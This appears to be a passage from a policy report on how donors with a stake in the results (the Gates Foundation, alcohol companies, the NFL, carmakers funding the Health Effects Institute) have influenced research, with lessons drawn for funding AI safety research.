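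Birn pointed out that existing measures could prevent about two-thirds of child deaths. A vaccine that needs no refrigeration would help a village without electricity, but electricity would also keep its food fresh and let children study after dark. Even a successful invention might do some harm. If everyone had a vaccine against diarrhea, for example, governments might feel less pressure to provide clean water. She wanted the foundation to study places such as Costa Rica and the Indian state of Kerala, where people lived long lives on low incomes. Her objection would apply even if the board had given every grant to the best applicant.

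The rest of the foundation's budget partly answered Birn's criticism. Grand Challenges was a small part of its spending, and much larger sums went to organizations that deliver existing vaccines and drugs. *How Do We Measure the Value of Grand Challenges?* (Buchsbaum, 2014) defended the program as a way to find interventions that would otherwise have come later or not at all. But some of Birn's criticism proved accurate. By 2014 Bill Gates had conceded that he had not thought enough about how to introduce new technologies where people lacked clean water. The foundation had also begun to invite projects that involved no new technology, and to give more grants to scientists in poor countries.

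Other critics looked at the foundation's spending as a whole. David McCoy, a public health researcher, analyzed $8.95 billion in grants from 1998 to 2007 and found that nearly two-thirds went to 20 organizations, many of them American. An editorial in The Lancet (2009) objected that the foundation gave heavily to malaria and HIV, relatively little to tuberculosis or child nutrition, and nothing to chronic diseases. The foundation declined the journal's invitation to reply, according to Crosscut's *'The Lancet' critique of the Gates Foundation* (2009). Philip Stevens of the International Policy Network, a think tank, dismissed McCoy as an activist who opposed private involvement in health on principle, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Research Study Raises Questions About Gates Foundation's Health Grants* reported.

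In late 2007, Arata Kochi, head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), made a more specific accusation in a memo to its director general. According to *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008), Kochi thought many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'". He said the foundation funded so many of them that independent reviewers were becoming hard to find. A scientist asked to review a colleague's proposal might depend on the same donor, so each had an interest in protecting the other's work, even without instructions from the foundation.

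Kochi also accused the foundation of pushing research it had paid for into WHO's official advice. His example was a plan to give babies an older malaria drug when they came for vaccinations at two, three and nine months. Early studies had found about 25% fewer malaria cases. However, each dose protected a baby for only a month, resistance to the drug was spreading, and the drug could occasionally cause a fatal reaction. Kochi wrote that when WHO's scientists objected, they met with "intense and aggressive opposition" from the foundation and the researchers it supported.

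Tadataka Yamada, who led the foundation's global health work, denied that it held scientists captive and said it encouraged outside review. He didn't know the details of the dispute over the drug, but said researchers often disagreed about policy. A WHO spokeswoman called Kochi's memo the view of one department and said the agency's policies were set by committees that included people without Gates funding.

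The memo is evidence of how one well-placed official, Kochi, saw the field, and he had an interest in protecting WHO's authority. It doesn't establish that any particular reviewer approved a bad proposal. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, agreed with Kochi based on his own experience with groups the foundation funded, but he often criticized organizations working on malaria. Kochi later left the job. According to Global Policy Forum, WHO said he was on leave for reasons unrelated to his comments.

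The donor's influence is easier to see in what malaria researchers chose to work on. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. According to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria*, the foundation then emphasized a vaccine that stops mosquitoes from spreading the parasite. A person who received it could still fall ill, but mosquitoes that bit them could not infect anyone else. Such a vaccine is much more useful for eradication than for protecting the vaccinated child, so the foundation's new goal changed which research looked worthwhile.

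The foundation's money also made the field much larger. In the late 1990s the world spent as little as $84 million a year on malaria research, and drug companies had largely abandoned the field. From 2000 to early 2008 the foundation alone put in about $1.2 billion, or around $150 million a year. Without that money, a researcher with an unfashionable idea might have had no better chance, although fewer of her reviewers would probably have shared a sponsor.

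### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety funding is concentrated in the way that worried Kochi. Coefficient Giving is the field's largest philanthropic funder, so reviewers and applicants will often depend on the same donor. Excluding reviewers who work for an applicant doesn't solve this. A host could reduce the problem by asking reviewers to declare their funders as well as their employers, and by recruiting reviewers from neighboring fields who don't depend on AI safety grants.

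Birn's criticism also applies to the Alignment Project, whose agenda left little room for asking whether companies should build very powerful systems at all. Grand Challenges at least asked scientists worldwide for topics before its board chose any, whereas universities apparently had no say in AI Forge's list. An open call for topics costs little, and if the host published the suggestions, outsiders could see which ones the funders turned down.

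Before announcing a new phase, AI safety funders could also set aside money to finish the last awards, as the India Alliance did. This matters for a researcher who takes on a doctoral student for five years with a grant that lasts one or two. H3Africa's permanent archive would be harder to copy. A team can deposit its code and results, but it usually can't archive a company's model, so later researchers may be unable to repeat the experiment once the company withdraws the model.

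Global health has better ways than AI safety to discover that a donor was wrong. Researchers can count malaria cases in babies who received a drug and babies who didn't, and WHO's committees can reject the drug even if the donor likes it. Nobody can yet run a comparable test of whether a method would keep a much more capable AI system under control. AI safety funders therefore have to rely more on expert opinion, so it does more harm if most of the experts have the same sponsor.

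The Gates Foundation could also stop funding a successful project and hope that a manufacturer would take over. If a foundation stops paying for tests of AI models, the most likely private replacement is a company that makes the models. The researchers would keep their jobs, but they would be testing their funder's products, a conflict of interest that Wellcome and the Gates Foundation mostly avoided.

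## Two NIH studies paid for by interested industries

NIH has also accepted research money from donors with a stake in the results. Five alcohol companies agreed to pay for most of a trial of moderate drinking, and the National Football League (NFL) pledged $30 million for research on brain injuries. Both arrangements went through the Foundation for the NIH, and neither the companies nor the league was supposed to influence the science. Problems with the alcohol trial began while NIH was still planning it. The football dispute came late in the process, when the league learned who was likely to get a grant.

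### A trial of one drink a day

In many surveys, moderate drinkers have less heart disease than people who don't drink. This doesn't prove that alcohol protects the heart, because moderate drinkers also tend to be wealthier, and some non-drinkers gave up alcohol because they were already ill. A trial that randomly assigns people to drink or abstain would avoid both problems, and researchers had been calling for one for more than a decade.

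Kenneth Mukamal, a Harvard scientist, led the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health (MACH) trial. BioCentury's *NIH ends funding for alcohol study* (2018) describes a plan to compare one serving of alcohol a day with none in about 7,800 people aged 50 and over who were at risk of heart disease. The researchers would count new cases of cardiovascular disease, and new cases of diabetes among people who didn't already have it.

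NIH's National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism committed $20 million over ten years. Private donors committed $67.7 million, about 77% of the combined sum. Most press reports put the total cost at $100 million, which would make the private share about two-thirds. Healio (2018) names the corporate donors as Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard.

In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that officials from the alcohol institute had met industry groups several times in 2013 and 2014 to discuss funding, according to KFF Health News' *NIH suspends enrollment in drinking study*. NIH's director, Francis Collins, ordered two reviews, one by the agency's management office and one by a working group of his advisory committee. NIH suspended enrollment in May and ended the trial on June 15, after the advisory committee voted unanimously to stop it. DAIC (2018)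 reports that the trial had enrolled 105 people, just over 1% of the planned number.

### How the trial came to suit its donors

In its formal response that December, NIH (2018) reported the working group's finding that the alcohol institute's staff had early and frequent contact with industry representatives, many of whom worked for companies that later donated. PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018) adds that these contacts began in 2013 and looked like an attempt to persuade the industry to pay.

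*$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* reports that officials sought the companies' support by telling executives the trial could supply the evidence needed "if alcohol is to be recommended as part of a healthy diet". NIH's investigators concluded that staff and industry representatives appeared to have deliberately slanted the scientific premise toward showing a benefit.

Mukamal, too, was in close, frequent contact with beer and liquor executives while he designed the study, according to an internal report described in KFF Health News' *165-page internal NIH report lays bare just how cozy scientists were*.

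The working group also worried that the trial might be too small to detect harm. Alcohol can cause cancer, but a trial that is big enough to find an effect on heart disease may not be big enough to find one on cancer. Suppose that 600 of the 3,900 people told to abstain would develop heart disease during the trial, and that a daily drink cuts the risk by 15%. The drinkers would then have about 90 fewer cases, nearly three times the difference that chance would typically produce. Now suppose that 80 abstainers would develop a particular cancer and that drinking raises that risk by 10%. The drinkers would have only eight more cases, which is well within the range of chance. The researchers could then honestly report a clear benefit and no significant harm, even though the drink had caused some cancers. (These numbers are invented, but the problem affects any trial of a common benefit and a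 rarer harm.)

Finally, officials steered the competition. Two or three scientists helped shape the call for proposals as NIH staff were writing it, and later led the trial. The working group found emails in which senior staff made clear they wanted to avoid open competition. It concluded that these staff had effectively directed the money to an investigator they had already chosen.

### Why the formal protections failed

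NIH had several protections in place. Its staff were not allowed to solicit donations in the way they did for the trial. The Foundation for the NIH held the companies' money so that the researchers would not receive it directly from a brewer. A joint committee of NIH and the foundation vetted partnerships, and Mukamal's team still had to apply for the grant.

The staff broke the rule on soliciting before the foundation became involved, and DAIC reports that NIH found the foundation had acted properly. Some of the staff had hidden key facts from the foundation and from their own colleagues, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018). Officials had told the companies what the trial might show before the foundation took their money. Although an intermediary can stop a donor from calling a researcher to complain about a result,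 it can't undo an earlier conversation it doesn't know about.

The vetting committee had a similar problem. Its form covered whether an NIH institute had identified possible donors, but not how often staff had met them or what they had discussed. NIH later found nothing wrong with its agreement with the foundation, which suggests that a study can be compromised even when everyone follows the written terms.

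Merit review came too late to help, because if a call fits one team's plans, even honest reviewers may well rate that team's proposal highest. An outside council could have noticed the problem, but NIH never presented the call at an open council session. Scientific American also reports that staff and outside researchers had biased the review process itself in favor of specific scientists.

Disclosure was patchy. The Foundation for the NIH listed the five companies on its website, but the public registry of clinical trials named only the alcohol institute as sponsor, and the trial's own website didn't mention the companies. *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (Mukamal, 2017), the trial's protocol, also lists only the institute under "Funded by" on its title page. A reader who checked the trial's main documents could easily have thought taxpayers were paying for all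 of it.

NIH staff and the researchers receive more blame in the published findings than the companies do. There seems to be no public evidence that a brewer demanded a particular design, and brewers may not have needed to. *The emperor has no clothes*, a review of research on the alcohol industry, argues that seeking company money was enough to bias the trial, which it describes as designed to avoid showing harm. This is plausible, because people who need a donor's money tend to propose studies the donor would like.

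### Whether NIH should have finished the trial

One could argue that NIH gave up a useful experiment. Random assignment would still have removed the main weakness of the surveys, whoever paid for the trial, and NIH could have enlarged it or added outside supervision.

Collins doubted that the results could influence anyone's decisions. George Koob, who directed the alcohol institute, called the trial "irrevocably damaged", according to MPR News' *NIH cancels study of possible alcohol effects* (2018). They were probably right, because people would have believed a finding of harm, which went against the donors' interests, but doubted a finding of benefit. The trial's design also made a benefit much easier to detect than a rare harm. Stopping with 105 people enrolled cost less than stopping after several thousand had joined, though the trial had already spent $11.8 million of the donors' money,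 according to Healio.

Even if NIH had wanted to continue the trial, it would have had less money. In early June 2018, a week before the cancellation, Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew a $15 million commitment, Williams reported in *Anheuser-Busch Won't Fund Controversial NIH Alcohol Study*. That was more than a fifth of the private funding for the trial, which was planned to last ten years.

### The football league and the Boston University study

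The NFL's dispute with NIH was about a Boston University study of football and brain disease. Evidence that football causes lasting brain damage could expose the league to lawsuits and discourage parents from letting their children play. After the league learned who was likely to run the study, its money did not go to the project, and NIH paid instead.

In 2016 the Democratic staff of a House committee published a report accusing the league of trying to influence NIH's choice. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said in *House report NFL attempted to influence brain injury study* that the league had used its "unrestricted gift" to try to steer money away from a critic. He added that the league's agreement with NIH clearly barred it from grant selection. ABC7 News reported that Walter Koroshetz, director of NIH's institute for neurological disorders, told the committee's investigators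 he knew of no other case of a private donor trying to intervene in grant selection.

The league rejected the allegations, saying it had raised its concerns through the proper channels. It also complained that the report criticized doctors on the league's medical committee though no one had interviewed them. A spokesman had earlier said that the league had no "veto power" over how the $30 million was spent and that NIH made all the funding decisions, according to HuffPost's *Bombshell Report*.

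Even if the spokesman's statement was true, the league could still influence NIH's choice. It couldn't forbid NIH to fund the Boston team, but if it withheld its money, NIH had to pay for the study itself or give it up. An agency with a fixed budget can pay only by spending less on something else. A donor can therefore make an unwelcome choice expensive for the agency without having a vote. Intel's annual donations to NSF carried the same risk.

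The Republicans on the same House committee saw NIH's role differently. *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study* (Fainaru-Wada and Fainaru, 2016) reports that the committee's Republican leaders sent a 21-page letter to the health department's inspector general, asking for an independent review. They suggested that NIH officials had engaged with the league's representatives throughout the process. If so, the league might reasonably have thought its views were welcome, and NIH would share the blame for not enforcing its own agreement. It is unclear what came of the request. Both documents were partisan, but they are compatible, because the league could have pressed NIH and NIH could have made it too easy to do so.

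### What NIH changed

NIH's response of December 2018 mainly covers the period before a call for proposals. The agency added questions to its partnership form about how often staff had met a potential donor and what kinds of contact they had. It also decided that its institutes should present planned calls at a public meeting, and that outside scientists should not help write them, even if they had attended a workshop on the subject. NIH wanted workshops held to inform a call to be open online or, at a minimum, to have their participants, slides and a summary published. Applicants who hadn't attended could then learn at least some of what the others knew.

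NIH also said it must make the final decisions on a trial's design and data analysis. Before accepting money, officials were to consider the donor's mission, the size of the gift, any restrictions on it, and whether the donor might expect something in return. NIH planned a central record of partnerships its institutes had turned down for non-scientific reasons such as reputation. Without one, a company refused by one institute could try another that didn't know about the refusal.

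NIH drafted a scoring sheet with ten criteria, each scored zero or one. A partnership gets a point if it presents no real or perceived conflict of interest, or if the institute has proposed an adequate way to manage one. It gets another if it makes good use of resources from several sectors. The sheet adds up the points but sets no passing score, so a partnership could get a high total despite a zero for conflicts of interest. Treating that criterion as a requirement would be safer.

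The new form also relies on the people it is meant to check. Staff describe their own contacts with donors, and the institute's director signs to confirm that they followed appropriate procedures "to the extent possible". Staff at the alcohol institute, some of them senior, had concealed their contacts. More detailed questions might not have stopped them from lying, though they would have made a lie easier to prove later.

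NIH also told its institutes to review their partnerships from the previous two years for similar problems. The dispute with the football league had been public for more than two years, but NIH set no rule for cases where a donor refuses to pay after merit review, perhaps because the alcohol case had prompted the review.

At the time, NIH was also considering the ethics of industry partnerships in opioid research. Its advisory committee took up a working group's report on the subject on April 6, 2018, according to the agency's *2017–2020 ACD Meetings*.

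### Rules a joint program could adopt

A host could keep a log of contacts with possible donors, starting with the first conversation, and publish it with the call. Each entry would need only the date, the people present, the subject and any documents they exchanged. The documents are the most important part, because the alcohol institute's staff would have been less likely to hint at a place for alcohol in dietary advice if they had known that rival applicants would read their pitch. A company might be reluctant to discuss its product's weaknesses on the record, so the host could delay publishing an entry that describes an unfixed security flaw.

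Because staff can leave things out of a log, the host should also have different people raise the money and write the call. An official who has spent two years persuading a company to pay has a strong reason to give it the study it expects. (The Health Effects Institute, which a US regulator and the vehicle industry fund jointly, is an attempt to build this kind of separation into a whole organization.)

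NIH's ban on outside scientists writing calls would be hard to copy in AI safety, where agencies often need outside experts to identify which questions are worth asking. The host could instead publish a draft call for a month of comments and list everyone who contributed to it. Anyone who wrote part of the final text would be ineligible for that round. The program would lose some good applicants, but fewer than if it barred everyone who gave advice.

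Before making an award, the host should ask experts with no ties to the donor whether the study could detect a result the donor would dislike. Suppose an AI company helps pay for a trial of whether its coding assistant helps programmers fix security flaws. A hundred tasks might be enough to show that people work faster, but would be far too few to show that the assistant introduces a disastrous new flaw in one of every thousand tasks. The host could enlarge the trial, or at least require the researchers to state in advance which harms the trial is too small to find.

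Donors should also pay in advance, because a promise to stay out of selection is weak if they can see who wins before paying. The host could require donors to put their full share of each round into the intermediary's account before the reviewers meet, as a gift to the whole program rather than to particular projects. Under this rule, the football league could still have objected to the Boston team, but it could not have withheld its money. The rule will put off some donors, especially companies that set their budgets each year, though paying for one round at a time would make it easier for them. The agreement should also say what happens to unspent money if the host cancels the program. If the money automatically goes back to the donor, a donor that has lost interest could gain from a scandal that ends the program.

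This rule would exclude parallel awards such as Amazon's in the fairness program, in which the company signed its own agreement with each winner. A host that wants to keep parallel awards could require the partner to commit in writing to fund every project the host selects. The host could also reserve enough of its own money to finish the work if the partner breaks that commitment.

A ban on vetoes shouldn't stop a donor from pointing out a real problem, such as a reviewer who has worked closely with the winning team. The host can let donors object under the same conditions as anyone else, in writing and to an official outside the program, and publish the objection with the response. Under that rule, the league's complaint would have been on the record from the start, and Congress would not have had to reconstruct it.

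A company that contributes access to an AI model can't easily provide it all in advance. A host could ask for a written guarantee that access will last as long as the project, on terms no worse than those for ordinary customers. It would be simpler for the company to give cash that the researchers use to buy access, though the company could still refuse to sell to them.

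## The Health Effects Institute, paid for by a regulator and an industry

For more than forty years, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, has studied how vehicle exhaust harms people. Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them, each pay for part of this work. HEI is the closest precedent for AI companies paying for research on the dangers of their own models.

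In 1977 Congress changed the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were already on bad terms. Dan Greenbaum, who was president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) when he wrote *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), calls the result "dueling, defensive science" that did little to advance understanding. The EPA had reason to doubt a carmaker's study that found exhaust harmless, and the carmakers had as much reason to doubt the EPA's studies. In 1978 and 1979 the EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives looked for a better way to produce research they could all trust, and HEI opened in 1980.

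EPA and the industry were each meant to pay about half of HEI's budget. HEI describes its funding as "balanced", and an interviewer in India Environment Portal's *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust* put the industry's share at 50%. According to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), the agency awarded HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year. The industry's half came from 24 companies in 1986 and now comes from 19, including Ford, Toyota and the engine maker Cummins, so no single manufacturer can threaten the budget by leaving.

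### How HEI keeps its sponsors away from the studies

The sponsors have a formal say in appointments only to the board of directors. The EPA's administrator and the main companies have to agree on its members, so the board is not fully independent of them, but each side can presumably object to someone too close to the other. Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal, chaired it from 1980 to 2001. The current chair, Richard Meserve, once led the US nuclear regulator. None of the directors listed in the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) works for the EPA or a vehicle maker.

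The board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses studies through open competition, and the Review Committee examines the results. HEI keeps them separate because people who picked a study have some reason to defend it. The Alignment Project had a similar worry about the experts who helped applicants improve their proposals.

HEI publishes every result, whether or not it shows harm, with a commentary by the Review Committee. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full report on every analysis they ran. Suppose a team compares twelve pollutants with asthma rates and finds one apparent link. A journal article might describe only that link, which could easily be due to chance, while readers of the full report would also see the eleven comparisons that showed no link. HEI can also inspect all the underlying data.

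Sponsors influence the topics HEI studies. HEI works to a five-year plan, and it consulted its government and industry sponsors, nongovernmental organizations and others on the current one, according to its *Strategic Plan 2025–2030* (2025). A carmaker can therefore argue for more research on particles from tires, for example, but it can't choose the research team, score the proposals (as funders of the Alignment Project may) or read a draft and ask for changes. Because the core sponsors fund HEI as a whole, a company that dislikes one study can't decline to pay for just that study, the way the football league did at NIH.

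Some of HEI's findings are awkward for its funders. A study of air pollution and births that it published in 2025, led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against traffic congestion seemed to have made little difference. The first finding supports regulating its industry funders' products, and the second would disappoint the officials who tried to reduce congestion.

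### The reanalysis of 2000

HEI's most important test concerned fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. Two large studies had compared death rates in American cities with different levels of these particles. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, found that the death rate was 26% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest. The American Cancer Society study of 1995, which covered many more cities, found a difference of 17%.

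The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. It expected the limits to prevent 20,000 deaths and bring benefits worth at least $69 billion a year. Arnett (2010), in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*, puts the limits' cost at no less than $70 billion a year and sees no benefit. With that much at stake, industry groups and members of Congress questioned whether the studies were reliable. Critics couldn't easily check, because the data included private information about the participants.

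Industry, Congress and the EPA called for a reanalysis, and HEI was in a good position to organize one because it could give a new team the confidential records without handing them to either side. The team, led by the statistician Daniel Krewski, had access to all the data.

For the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records for errors and recalculated the published numbers. It then tried other statistical models to see whether the link between particles and deaths would disappear. Poverty could explain part of the link, so the team tested the influence of income and education, along with climate and other pollutants.

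The original findings held up in both stages. The team also found that the risk from pollution was lower among people with more education, though it couldn't determine why from the data, and that sulfur dioxide, too, was linked to deaths. Sulfur dioxide comes mostly from burning coal and other sulfur-rich fuels and much less from cars, so a vehicle maker could fairly have asked how much of the harm was due to its products.

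A reanalysis can find mistakes in calculation and bad choices of method, but it can do little about flaws in the measurements themselves, such as readings from an air monitor that stood somewhere much dirtier than the streets where people lived. Confirming the two studies this way therefore provided weaker evidence than repeating them with different people would have.

The EPA kept relying on the research. The carmakers seem to have made no well-known statement accepting or rejecting the result, but they kept funding HEI, though they were free to stop. Some opponents of the limits were not persuaded. Arnett, whose paper was published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, still called the associations weak. He is right in the sense that 17% is a small difference next to the effect of smoking, and a small hidden bias could produce it. But Krewski's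 team had spent its second stage looking for exactly that kind of bias. A small increase in risk also adds up to many deaths when most of the country breathes the same air. In 2013 the Republican-controlled House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the studies' data, so the argument over access continued for at least thirteen years after the reanalysis.

HEI has continued to check this research, including its own. In 2002 investigators at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems with the statistical model used in most studies of how deaths vary with daily pollution. HEI published revised analyses of one affected study, a large project it had funded, and of other studies the EPA had selected. In 2009 it published a longer follow-up of the American Cancer Society study, which again confirmed the risks and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much more common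 than researchers had thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

### Slowness and caution

HEI's method takes time. In 1986, six years after HEI opened, GAO's *Air Quality Standards* counted 49 projects under way, at a cost of about $15 million, and only 4 completed. By 2000 HEI had published more than 100 research reports, but the Review Committee's work still takes up a good part of a study's life. At the end of 2025, HEI listed 31 unfinished studies, 18 of which had reports in its review process. The reanalysis came out three years after the EPA had set its limits. That delay is tolerable in research on soot, but if a team took three years to reanalyze a test of an AI model, the company would probably have stopped offering the model by then.

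HEI also takes no positions on policy. Greenbaum explains that the board feared people might read any new result as a defense of a position HEI had already taken. This means HEI can spend years establishing that a pollutant kills people and then leave others to argue for a limit. That is probably the right choice for a body that needs both sides to believe it, provided someone else is willing to make the argument.

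Another worry is that a body like HEI will avoid controversy. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) argues that industry-funded organizations "gravitate toward consensus". HEI's reanalysis is a good counterexample, because it confirmed a finding that many companies would have liked to see overturned. The charge is harder to answer when it concerns the choice of topics, because if both sponsors preferred to avoid a question, it might never enter the five-year plan, and outsiders would have no report to reveal the omission.

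### Funding in 2025 and 2026

HEI depends on the goodwill of both sponsors, who decide every five years whether to continue. In 2025 the government was the less steady of the two. These are the main sources of HEI's income for the years ending June 30:

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for research on air pollution and health | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| EPA contracts for research on energy | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
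| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| All income, including other sources | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

The EPA's total contribution rose slightly, but the energy contracts pay for a separate program, mainly on pollution from oil and gas wells, and the grants for HEI's original work fell by almost half. If all the industry money went to that original work, the companies' share of its funding rose from about 55% to about 70%. The true share may be lower, because HEI's supporters also include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, and the accounts don't separate their money from the carmakers'. An institute in this position can either accept that it looks more and more like an industry body, or ask the companies to cut their payments to match the government's and do even less research.

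The fall may partly reflect timing, as the EPA's previous five-year grant was ending. HigherGov, a site that compiles federal award records, lists a new EPA award for HEI's 2025–2030 plan. But in 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which was responsible for the EPA fact sheet on the partnership. The American Thoracic Society's *Senate Appropriations Committee Provides Small Increase for NIH, Cut for CDC* quotes the committee as "appalled" by the planned closure.

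HEI spent about $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025. Its net assets have fallen from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years, and donors have restricted the use of nearly two-thirds of what is left. It was still planning new studies for 2026, including a program on measuring pollution by satellite. It has also found other donors for its work abroad, including Coefficient Giving. There seem to be no published accounts yet for the year to June 2026.

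### What an AI version would need

No one seems to have proposed a detailed copy of HEI for AI, but some proposals share parts of its design. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund under an independent nonprofit, so that no company would pay its own assessor directly. Its precedent is the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund, which is discouraging because the companies' own association ended up running that fund. The Technology Policy Institute wants a body that would study companies' incentives and whether their safety frameworks constrain them. The body would also analyze accidents to produce "shared facts", which is close to what HEI did with the two particle studies. It would not need access to the companies' models.

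Carmakers had a reason to join HEI that AI companies mostly lack. The law already required them to test their emissions, and the EPA could set limits on what they sold. Paying for joint research was probably cheaper than fighting over rival studies, and they could expect the results to matter. The UK AI Security Institute can't keep a dangerous model off the market. The European Union is a better candidate for regulatory sponsor, since its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developers of general-purpose models. Without a sponsor of that kind, an AI institute would have no one to counter the companies in discussions about its board or research plan.

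It would also need something stable to measure. Fine particles are measured in micrograms, a unit that did not change between 1980 and 2000, and officials record deaths in much the same way everywhere in the United States. Researchers have no equally settled unit for how deceptive a model is, and a score can change when the test is reworded or the model is updated. KRDO, a Colorado television station, said that rating AI tools for children will probably be much harder than judging how a car behaves in a crash. It was reporting on the Youth AI Safety Institute, an industry-backed lab that the nonprofit Common Sense Media is launching to test such tools.

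This is more a reason to start with measurement than to give up. HEI still pays for studies of how to measure pollution, such as one led by Lianne Sheppard of the University of Washington on how often a mobile monitor has to take samples. An AI institute could spend its first years finding out which tests give the same result when a different laboratory runs them. It would still have no direct way to measure the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

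AI developers may have less reason than carmakers to want the facts settled. A carmaker designs an engine years before selling it, so an early and reliable answer about a pollutant can save it from an expensive mistake. Carmakers also share the blame for pollution, since exhaust from a Ford and a Toyota mixes in the same air, whereas a finding about one company's chatbot affects that company alone. As long as no law depends on the answer, a developer may lose little by leaving the question open, though this could change if insurers or large customers began to demand evidence of safety. An AI institute could make joining easier for developers by studying training methods they all use and leaving others to rank models, much as HEI studies pollutants rather than brands.

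A reanalysis would be a sensible first job for a similar institute in AI safety. When a developer and an outside laboratory disagree about whether a model tried to deceive its testers, the evidence is often in records that the developer won't release because they contain trade secrets or details of how to misuse the model. An institute that both sides trusted could read all the records, check a sample for errors, rerun the tests with different wording, and publish its findings but not the records. It could do this for one dispute, with a few million dollars and a temporary board, before anyone had to agree on a permanent institution.

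## Whether a sponsor's money changes what research finds

HEI's founders assumed that people would distrust a study of exhaust that a carmaker had paid for. Medical researchers have tested whether that kind of distrust is fair by checking whether company-sponsored trials come out differently from the rest. They can do this because most published trials name their funders and many are similar enough to compare.

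### Trials that the maker pays for

The best evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that summarizes medical research. The review doesn't seem to have been updated since. It combined 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

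| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Reported favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Drew favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Drew conclusions that agreed with their results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio is the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. Suppose that 50 of every 100 independent studies find that a type of drug works. With a ratio of 1.27, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would find the same, or 14 more. The confidence interval allows for anything from about 58 to 69. (The 50 is an invented starting point.)

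The ratio for conclusions is a little higher, and conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. If they matched in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. Some of the sponsor's advantage therefore seems to come from how authors describe their results.

The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval is so wide that sponsored studies might report favorable results much more or much less often than other studies. This makes the review hard to apply to AI safety, where most of the research is about harms.

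Sloppy methods don't explain the difference. The standard "risk of bias" checklist for medical trials covers matters such as whether researchers assigned patients at random and kept track of them afterwards. Sponsored trials did about as well as the others on most items and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that the checklist can't detect an industry bias that exists in these trials.

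That conclusion is probably right, but this kind of comparison can't prove it. A company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail, so sponsored trials might succeed more often partly because companies are good at picking drugs. Good picking wouldn't explain why the conclusions in sponsored papers match their results less well.

The pattern also varies by field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of whether sponsorship is linked to positive results in surgery. Five found a link and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found a link.

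In nutrition the link looks much stronger. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favorable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's makers had paid for the whole study than when they had paid nothing. Odds ratios make the difference look larger than risk ratios do. If half of the independent studies were favorable, these odds would mean that 80% to 89% of the sponsored ones were. Among intervention studies, such as those that gave people a drink and measured the effects, none of the 16 with only industry money had an unfavorable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

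### How results can shift without fraud

A sponsor can influence which questions researchers study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of projects that food companies sponsored. About 40% dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of poor health and 10% with highly processed food. Each of the exercise studies may be sound, but together they draw attention away from what the sponsors sell. An AI company could similarly fund research on criminals who misuse chatbots but not on whether its own design choices make people dependent on chatbots.

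The choice of comparison can also favor the sponsor. Most of the industry-funded trials in a 2006 overview compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can be conducted honestly and well, and would pass the risk-of-bias checklist, but they don't show whether a competitor's drug is better. Similarly, a study could compare a developer's new safety filter with no filter and report a large improvement, though a cheaper filter might have done as well.

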